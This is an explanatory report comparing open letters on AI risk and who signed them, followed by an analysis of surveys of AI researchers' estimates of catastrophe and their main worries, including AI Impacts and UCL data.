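In September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him. Altman quickly agreed. Both their companies still released new models that month, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

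Anthropic then described its plans to investors in the document it filed before selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from this filing that the company would accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. He also found that the company's core business plan was to use AI to help build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this plan failed.

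## Does a letter's demand change who signs it?

Heads of AI companies have signed general warnings about AI but have mostly not signed demands that would stop their own work. Their employees have been more willing to sign such demands. Politicians, religious leaders, unions and actors have become much more prominent among signatories since 2025. Stronger demands may have attracted them, but organisers also had more reason to invite them once AI became a political issue.

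### Broad texts in 2015 and 2017

The 2015 letter on research priorities called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. This suited the AI researchers who signed it, since they would do that work, and it required nothing of the companies that employed some of them.

Two years later, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, so about 31 percent of the signatories came from the field. Some of them disagreed deeply about the dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the best-known people to predict human extinction from AI, signed the principles. So did Yann LeCun, who signed neither of the two 2023 letters. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei also signed.

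Dan Hendrycks kept the extinction statement short to unite experts behind it, but the Asilomar text contains 23 principles. The principles probably appealed to people as different as LeCun and Yudkowsky because they state values without specifying what those values require. Two researchers can agree that developers should not cut corners on safety even if one thinks today's systems need hardly any safety work.

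The 2017 signatories also included the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven, American Civil Liberties Union head Anthony Romero, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. So politicians and actors were signing texts about AI long before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence.

### Two calls for limits in autumn 2025

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists about 225 initial signatories. By a hand count, 39 of them (17 percent) worked for Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. The share from major AI companies was only slightly higher, at about 20 percent, on the extinction statement, which proposed no measures.

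These initial signatories include no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but they do include one founder of an AI developer, Jie Tang of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. At least seven of the 39 employees, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, later signed Pacing the Frontier. Most of the other initial signatories are professors or run non-profits, but some are public officials from several continents, such as Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, and a judge on Senegal's supreme court.

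Several people who had explained why they signed the pause letter also signed this call, including Moshe Vardi, Pierre Baldi and Alan Winfield. Even someone as sceptical of machine intelligence as Winfield can support a call to forbid particular uses, because an AI system can do harm without outsmarting anyone.

The superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition, followed on 22 October. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by naming the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton as signatories. Hardin also names the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actor Stephen Fry and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence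 ban* adds Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the Asilomar principles eight years earlier, signed this statement too.

None of these three accounts lists the head of a frontier AI company as a signatory, and the institute would surely have advertised Sam Altman's signature if it had one. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. Length can't explain why they signed that statement and apparently not the superintelligence one, since the first has 22 words and the second about 30. The important difference is that the superintelligence statement called for a prohibition, which would have applied to their own companies.

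The two statements also came from different organisers more than two years apart, and executives might have tired of open letters. But Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 and OpenAI publicly endorsed it, so they were still willing to support a text about slowing AI as long as it did not ask them to slow down yet.

Hinton's choices show that a person's job can matter as much as the letter's demand. He did not sign a request for a six-month pause while he worked for Google, but he signed a call for a prohibition two years after leaving.

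The demand for a prohibition does not seem to have deterred the general public from signing. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported more than 1,300 signatories, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. The total eventually reached about four times that of the pause letter. Prince Harry and Bannon, a former White House strategist, may have helped by reaching people who would not have read a letter about GPT-4.

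### Unions, churches and economists in 2026

Organisations play a much larger part in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose website describes its purpose as "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". The site displays the logos of 42 organisations that have endorsed it, none of which is a frontier AI company. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association also endorsed it, as did groups from opposite ends of American politics, such as the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

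These groups may have lent their support because of the subject. Teachers and actors have an obvious interest in a declaration that AI should not replace people, as parents' organisations do in what chatbots say to children. Their support is also hard to compare with individual signatures, because when a union endorses a text, its leaders decide, and the members may not know about it or agree with it.

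On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, technology executives and Nobel laureates released a short statement with a much milder demand, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). In the statement, which has the same title, they asked governments and businesses to prepare at once for an economic change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. They wanted more research on the economics of AI and institutions able to respond quickly.

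Nothing in the statement would have restricted an AI company, and people close to the companies signed it. They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the economist Anton Korinek, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. CMS names no current head of a frontier AI company and mentions no unions or religious groups, although the statement was largely about jobs. A union would have had as much reason to sign it as to endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration. If no unions signed, it was probably because economists circulated the statement among people they knew.

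### Letters that defend AI

BCS, the British professional body for information technology, wrote and circulated a July 2023 letter stating that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that more than 1,370 people signed it, including company founders, chief executives and academics.

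Most signatories of the BCS letter lived in the United Kingdom, probably because BCS has most of its contacts there. The letter had about twice as many signatories as the extinction statement, but this is weak evidence of which view was more common among AI researchers, because the letter was open to people from the whole technology industry, many of whom had never studied AI risk.

The two sides agreed more about policy than about the danger. BCS called a pause unrealistic and thought it would help "bad actors", but its letter asked for strong regulation, international collaboration and a code of conduct. The pause letter had also asked for regulation and shared protocols. BCS had its own interest in regulation, too. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, and a professional body would naturally expect a role in licensing them.

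Companies rather than individuals signed the 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison, 235 signed, including the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The letter argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. It also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

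Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap copies made by distillation would hurt its business. Nvidia can sell chips to everyone who runs an open model. Commercial interest predicts quite well which companies signed, although OpenAI, which also sells closed models, joined later.

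### A statement against one company

In November 2026, critics and advocates of AI safety both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety organised the 69-word statement, which appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It asks people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but does not call for a law or a pause.

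The launch-day list has 92 names. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source software advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, among the signatories. Hendrycks said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos", signed along with the leaders of three PauseAI organisations. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, and so did Émile Torres, who blames longtermists for promoting AGI in the first place.

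The letter's wording allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign it. The first sentence attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Soares can sign because he thinks the warning is right, and someone who thinks it absurd can sign because a company should not frighten people about a technology while racing to build it. The complaint about lobbying suits supporters of open models, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the phrase "in the name of the greater good" would appeal to critics of effective altruism. Signing is therefore evidence of distrust of Anthropic, but almost no evidence of how likely a signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

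The statement also suggests that a specific text can unite people who disagree. It names one company and makes specific accusations, which people can accept without holding any theory of AI risk.

Many of the 92 signatories have no special expertise in AI. At least a dozen are professors of mathematics or mathematical physics, including three winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. This concentration suggests that some of the mathematicians recruited their colleagues. Other signatories include philosophers, law professors, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

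Nobody on the launch-day list names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as a current employer. Much of the criticism of Anthropic would also apply to its competitors, though their employees might have welcomed criticism of a rival. The list does include people who run other AI businesses, such as Wolf and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now leads River AI. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the superintelligence statement, are not on it.

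The number of signatories rose quickly, from about 430 by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) to more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Hendrycks signed the statement and runs the Center for AI Safety, which collected the names. His newsletter says the center led the effort, but the center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing, so readers could easily have thought that the coalition formed without an organiser.

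Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly, but a spokesperson did respond to the wider criticism when *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the company's break with many safety advocates. The spokesperson said that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This does not answer the specific accusations about weaker pledges and lobbying. The company and its critics agree more about the danger itself than their dispute suggests, since Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

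### How far can the letters be compared?

| Letter | What it asked for | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities (2015) | Research on robust and beneficial AI | AI researchers from universities and industry | None obvious |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Support for 23 broad principles | 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others | None obvious |
| British letter (July 2023) | Standards and regulation, with no "AI doom" | More than 1,370 founders, executives and academics | Most of the world outside Britain |
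| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours | Academics, officials, non-profits, staff of AI companies | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | A prohibition until it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 by August 2026, including scientists, royals, politicians and actors | Heads of frontier AI companies |
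| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Humans in charge of AI | 42 organisations shown, including unions and religious groups | Frontier AI companies |
| "We Must Act Now" (July 2026) | Preparation for economic disruption | More than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives | Unions and religious groups, as far as reported |
| Open-weights letter (July 2026) | Freedom to publish and distil models | 235 companies | Anthropic |
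| MisAnthropic Statement (November 2026) | Rejection of Anthropic's bid for power | More than 1,000, including academics, activists and founders | Staff of frontier AI companies, at launch |

Company leaders signed or endorsed texts that left their own companies free to continue their work, and mostly avoided the others. The exceptions tend to be people whose companies had less to lose than their competitors did, which some suspected was true of Elon Musk when he signed the pause letter.

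The evidence that prohibitions attract politicians, clergy, unions and celebrities is weaker. The superintelligence statement had more of them than any earlier letter, but it appeared when millions of people were using chatbots and governments were arguing about AI. In 2017, few bishops or trade unionists would have had a reason to think about superintelligence. The institute could also choose whom to approach, and well-known people from outside the industry would make a call that required "strong public buy-in" look more convincing.

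Comparing letters from the same organiser removes one of these differences but leaves others. The Future of Life Institute organised both the Asilomar principles and the superintelligence statement. Amodei signed the Asilomar principles before he had his own company, but by 2025 he was running one of the companies that a prohibition would have stopped. His absence from the superintelligence statement may therefore have as much to do with his new role as with the new demand.

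An organiser could isolate the effect of the demand by sending two versions of a letter to randomly chosen halves of an invitation list. One half would receive a general warning, and the other half would receive the same warning with a request for a prohibition. If 30 percent of AI researchers signed the first version and 15 percent signed the second, the demand would be the only plausible explanation. The organiser would have to keep the versions secret until everyone had answered, and would end up with two shorter lists of names instead of one. Campaigners want as many names as possible on one text, so they have little incentive to try this.

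## How likely do machine-learning researchers think a catastrophe is?

In the largest survey to ask them directly, published researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority thought such a catastrophe was likely. The researchers answered in October 2023, more than three years ago.

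### How AI Impacts surveyed researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 results. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for AI safety work, funded the research.

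Katja Grace, who led the surveys, and her colleagues invited researchers based on their publication records. For the 2023 survey, they collected about 21,800 names of people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778, or 15 percent, answered. For the 2022 survey, the team had contacted a random half of the authors from only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17 percent, answered.

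In these surveys, a machine-learning researcher is anyone with a recent paper at a leading venue. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many were early in their careers. People who build models at AI companies but do not publish were not eligible.

The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded at a much higher rate. It then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

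Some respondents had signed open letters or later did. AI Impacts thanked some of them by name, with their permission, including Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks, Neel Nanda and Benjamin Rosman. The survey results therefore describe published researchers in general, not just those who didn't sign.

### How the team asked about catastrophe

All respondents were asked to assume that there would one day be "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as people flourishing far more than before, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

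Near the end of the survey, respondents also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random. Half received a general version about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A quarter received a version that named people's inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The other quarter received the general version with a 100-year time limit. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

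The table shows the 2023 results. The means for the three direct questions come from an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
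| Extinction or severe disempowerment from loss of control over AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave higher probabilities, on average, than those asked about an AI catastrophe from any cause. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one possible cause and cannot be more likely than all the causes combined. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who got which question. Naming a specific cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

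The difference between a median of 5 percent and one of 10 percent reflects a small shift in opinion. On the general version, at least half the respondents answered 5 percent or less and 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, so almost nobody chose a number in between. On the loss-of-control version, 51 percent answered 10 percent or more, which was enough to raise the median to 10 percent.

The mean probability for the "extremely bad" outcome is lower than the mean for any of the direct questions, even though respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist. They also had to divide their probability between this outcome and four others, which probably discouraged very high numbers. Depending on the question, a journalist could accurately cite the same survey to report that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe or that more than 60 percent see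 less than a 10 percent chance.

Each of these numbers covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so it would include a future in which humanity survives but loses all say over what happens to it. Grace lists this as a limitation in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. Headlines about a "5 percent chance of extinction" therefore overstate the respondents' answers.

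### Why the mean is three times the median

The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the 1,321 researchers' answers to the general question with those of 241 language models. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and the highest answer was 100 percent. The models' answers varied far less, and the middle 90 percent ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, but the models had probably learned some of their answers from published surveys like the one the researchers answered.

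The mean of 16.2 percent depends heavily on the high answers. The lower half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to it. The upper half contribute at least 13.7 points, which puts their average at 27 percent or more. About one researcher in 20 answered 70 percent or more, and this group contributes at least 3.5 points, over a fifth of the mean.

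The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the estimate someone would reach by trusting every respondent equally, including those who were nearly certain of disaster and those who ruled it out.

The shares who gave at least 5, 10 and 25 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome show more of the distribution:

| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | Share of respondents in 2023 |
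|---|---|
| Less than 5% | about 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | about 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) points out that a median of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe. It also reports the average probability that respondents in 2022 gave to each of the five outcomes: 24 percent for extremely good, 26 percent for good on balance, 18 percent for neutral, 17 percent for bad on balance and 14 percent for extremely bad.

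Most respondents had mixed expectations. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. This helps explain how people such as Phillip Isola, who looked forward to new medicines, could sign a letter asking for a pause.

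### Which researchers give higher numbers?

Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The median was 9 percent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, and 5 percent among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". Thinking about these impacts may have made researchers more worried, but those who were already worried also had more reason to think about them.

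Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the issue put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, against 34 percent of those who had thought little about it. That would put the first group's median above 10 percent, but the next table lists a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more about the issue. The medians of 9 and 5 percent are safer to quote.

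AI Impacts argues that respondents who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have answered the survey out of fear of AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was the same as the median for all respondents. Only about 10 percent of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. These results are good evidence that a few committed activists did not produce the 5 percent figure, though they can't rule out subtler differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

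The median was 5 percent among researchers in both universities and industry. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who studied in Europe or North America. Women, about one in ten respondents, tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

In the 2023 survey, researchers with more experience were slightly less worried, although Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto are prominent among the people warning about AI. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 51 percent of those who had spent at least ten years in their current field and 48 percent of those with at least 20 years. The share varied even less with citations. It was 59 percent for people with more than 1,000 citations and 56 percent for those with more than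 10,000. Grace and colleagues do not give the sizes of these groups, so the differences may be partly chance.

### Did researchers become more worried?

In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, machine-learning researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5 percent. But their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in the two later surveys.

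According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, while the median estimate stayed the same.

ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median estimates for catastrophe did not change, but some other figures did.

| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
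|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Mean for an "extremely bad" outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Mean for extinction or severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean for extinction or severe disempowerment from loss of control | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has even odds | 2060 | 2047 |

The mean answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed, so the drop from 14 to 9 percent may not mean that researchers became less worried. Fewer than 170 people answered each of those questions in 2022, too few to detect a small change, but a fall of a third would probably have been visible. The drop may instead be due to missing answers. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered the question about the five outcomes, compared with 3 percent in 2023. If the less worried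 people were more likely to give up in 2022, that year's average would have been too high.

The wider range of conferences and journals surveyed in 2023 probably did not cause the change. More than half of that year's respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, and their opinions were very similar to the whole group's.

Researchers thus moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at everything 13 years earlier, but did not think a catastrophe any more likely. These views are compatible because someone can expect the danger sooner and still think humanity has the same chance of surviving it, although an earlier arrival would leave less time for safety research.

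Opinions on automated research, the subject of Pacing the Frontier, were also stable. In all three surveys, the team presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technology could advance more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Many published researchers therefore took the idea seriously years before employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for it.

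### What other surveys have found

Most surveys by other teams have also found that researchers see a small but real risk, though some of their numbers are lower. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2019 survey that asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same range of outcomes. Its 524 participants gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 percent, less than half the figure in any of the AI Impacts surveys. The consistent 5 percent median in the AI Impacts surveys may therefore partly reflect how AI Impacts finds and questions its respondents.

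In a 2022 survey, 36 percent of 327 natural language processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This doesn't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, because respondents may differ on whether a 1 percent chance counts as plausible.

In a forecasting study the same year, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38 percent. The experts' number is lower than that of the AI Impacts respondents, but the two groups do not necessarily disagree, since the forecasting study had a deadline and did not count disempowerment. The study also included few AI experts, and the uncertainty around their median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

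### Are there newer estimates?

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to be out yet. They would show whether another year of progress had changed the median, though the survey predates the staff statements of 2026.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more recent probabilities, from late 2025, for a much broader kind of disaster. It was a Delphi study, in which 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of what the others said. The experts judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If governments and companies took practical precautions, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and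 cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

These more alarming figures can't be compared directly with the median of 5 percent, because a catastrophe in the Delphi study could be a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That financial threshold is far below human extinction, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The study shows that experts expected serious harm from AI within a few years, but not whether researchers have raised their estimates of existential risk since 2023.

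*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone might favour slowing down whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

The age of the AI Impacts figures matters because machine-learning research has changed since the survey. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to carry out a machine-learning study and write a high-quality paper about it within about 19 years. Less than three years later, Alex Cloud of Anthropic was giving Claude instructions and letting it run his experiments. Cloud was still directing the work, so this did not fulfil the forecast, but respondents who had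 seen such systems might well have given different answers about the risk.

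## What worries researchers most, and do they want AI slowed?

When University College London asked thousands of AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, about 3 percent named existential risk. Far more named misuse, false information or job losses. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should advance. In 2023, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have changed their minds.

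### How UCL found and questioned researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team distrusted surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, because they thought such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They wanted researchers to describe their worries in their own words.

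To build a mailing list, the team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. The papers came from four categories: AI in general, machine learning, computer vision and language. They had 165,226 authors in total. The team emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

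The published response rate of 7.6 percent counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers the 4,260 of them who had also ticked the consent form, or about 4 percent of those invited. AI Impacts, which offered $50, had a response rate of 15 percent.

UCL defined AI researchers more broadly than AI Impacts did. AI Impacts required a recent paper at a leading conference or journal, while UCL could invite anyone who had co-written a paper in one of the four categories, including engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three-quarters of UCL's respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. The respondents worked in 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

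The open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received written answers from 3,718 people. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 for the whole set. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to well over 100.

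### What the researchers named

The table shows the 16 most common categories.

| Worry | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or others |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
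| General effects on society | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exploitation of private information |
| Performance | 4.0% | Errors and unreliability |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Too little, too much or bad regulation |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI that doesn't follow human values |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% | A few companies or people controlling AI |
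| Inequality | 3.8% | Unequal benefits and harms |
| Black box | 3.8% | Models that nobody can explain |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

The most common worry appears in only about one answer in ten. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, mentioned by roughly 126 people. Nearly a quarter of the answers mention some way people might use AI badly, through malice, carelessness, overuse or blind trust. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that such answers treat the technology and its makers as neutral and see its users as the problem. Smaller groups blame the makers, for example for chasing profit or taking other people's work as training data.

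Many of these worries also came up in Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with early signatories of the pause letter. Nearly every interviewee was afraid because nobody understands how the models work, while fewer than 4 percent of respondents to the UCL survey chose this worry. The interviewees could raise as many worries as they liked, but the UCL respondents had to choose one, so the difference doesn't show that signatories cared more about this.

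The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how the team separated its categories. One respondent wrote of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The team put this answer under "disempowerment", which had 1 percent of the answers, but AI Impacts would have counted such an outcome with extinction if it was severe and permanent. Adding disempowerment and "alignment and control" to existential risk gives at most 8.4 percent. Including vaguer answers about advanced AI and safety raises the maximum to 12 percent. Some answers probably belong to more than one of these categories, which would make the true totals lower.

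A combined category of that size would be near the top of the table, but combining other related worries would enlarge their categories too. Malicious use and misuse together account for up to 20 percent of the answers, so researchers who worried most about losing control of AI would still be a small minority.

The concerns people named were related to their opinions about AGI. About half the respondents (51 percent) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Few of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk, but they were more likely to do so (5 percent to 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent to 10 percent). This makes sense, since a person who doubts that anyone will build AGI has little reason to fear it.

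Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men. Respondents who worked at companies were more likely than others to name hype and jobs, and almost none named environmental harm.

### How can 3 percent fit with a median of 5 percent?

The UCL result doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The UCL figure of 3 percent is a share of people, while the 5 percent is how likely the median researcher thought that outcome was.

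Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of one day wiping out humanity, and that fake videos have a 95 percent chance of misleading voters at the next election. She would answer 5 percent when AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, but could reasonably say fake videos when UCL asked what worries her most. If every researcher answered as she did, the median probability of extinction would be 5 percent and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

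The AI Impacts survey, which produced the median of 5 percent, suggests that many researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79 percent. Dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, were both at 73 percent, and worsening inequality was at 71 percent.

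Some people would object that the imaginary researcher has her priorities wrong. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 400 million deaths, which is far worse than a misled electorate. Anyone who ranks dangers by probability times harm should put extinction first, even at a much lower probability. Either most researchers do not rank their worries this way, or they do not take their own extinction estimates literally.

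Researchers answering the UCL question weren't asked to do any such calculation. "Most worries you" could mean the most likely harm, the nearest one, or the one a researcher's own work might cause. Someone who expects a catastrophe only in the distant future may give it a substantial probability and still not worry about it.

The survey is good evidence that extinction does not preoccupy most researchers, but poor evidence that they dismiss the risk. A respondent who named jobs might also have been very concerned about extinction, but had no way to say so in the survey. Some readers will still take the results as dismissal. A Responsible AI UK article by a member of the UCL team is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

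### Benefits against risks

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87 percent of researchers in the UCL survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 percent. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers.

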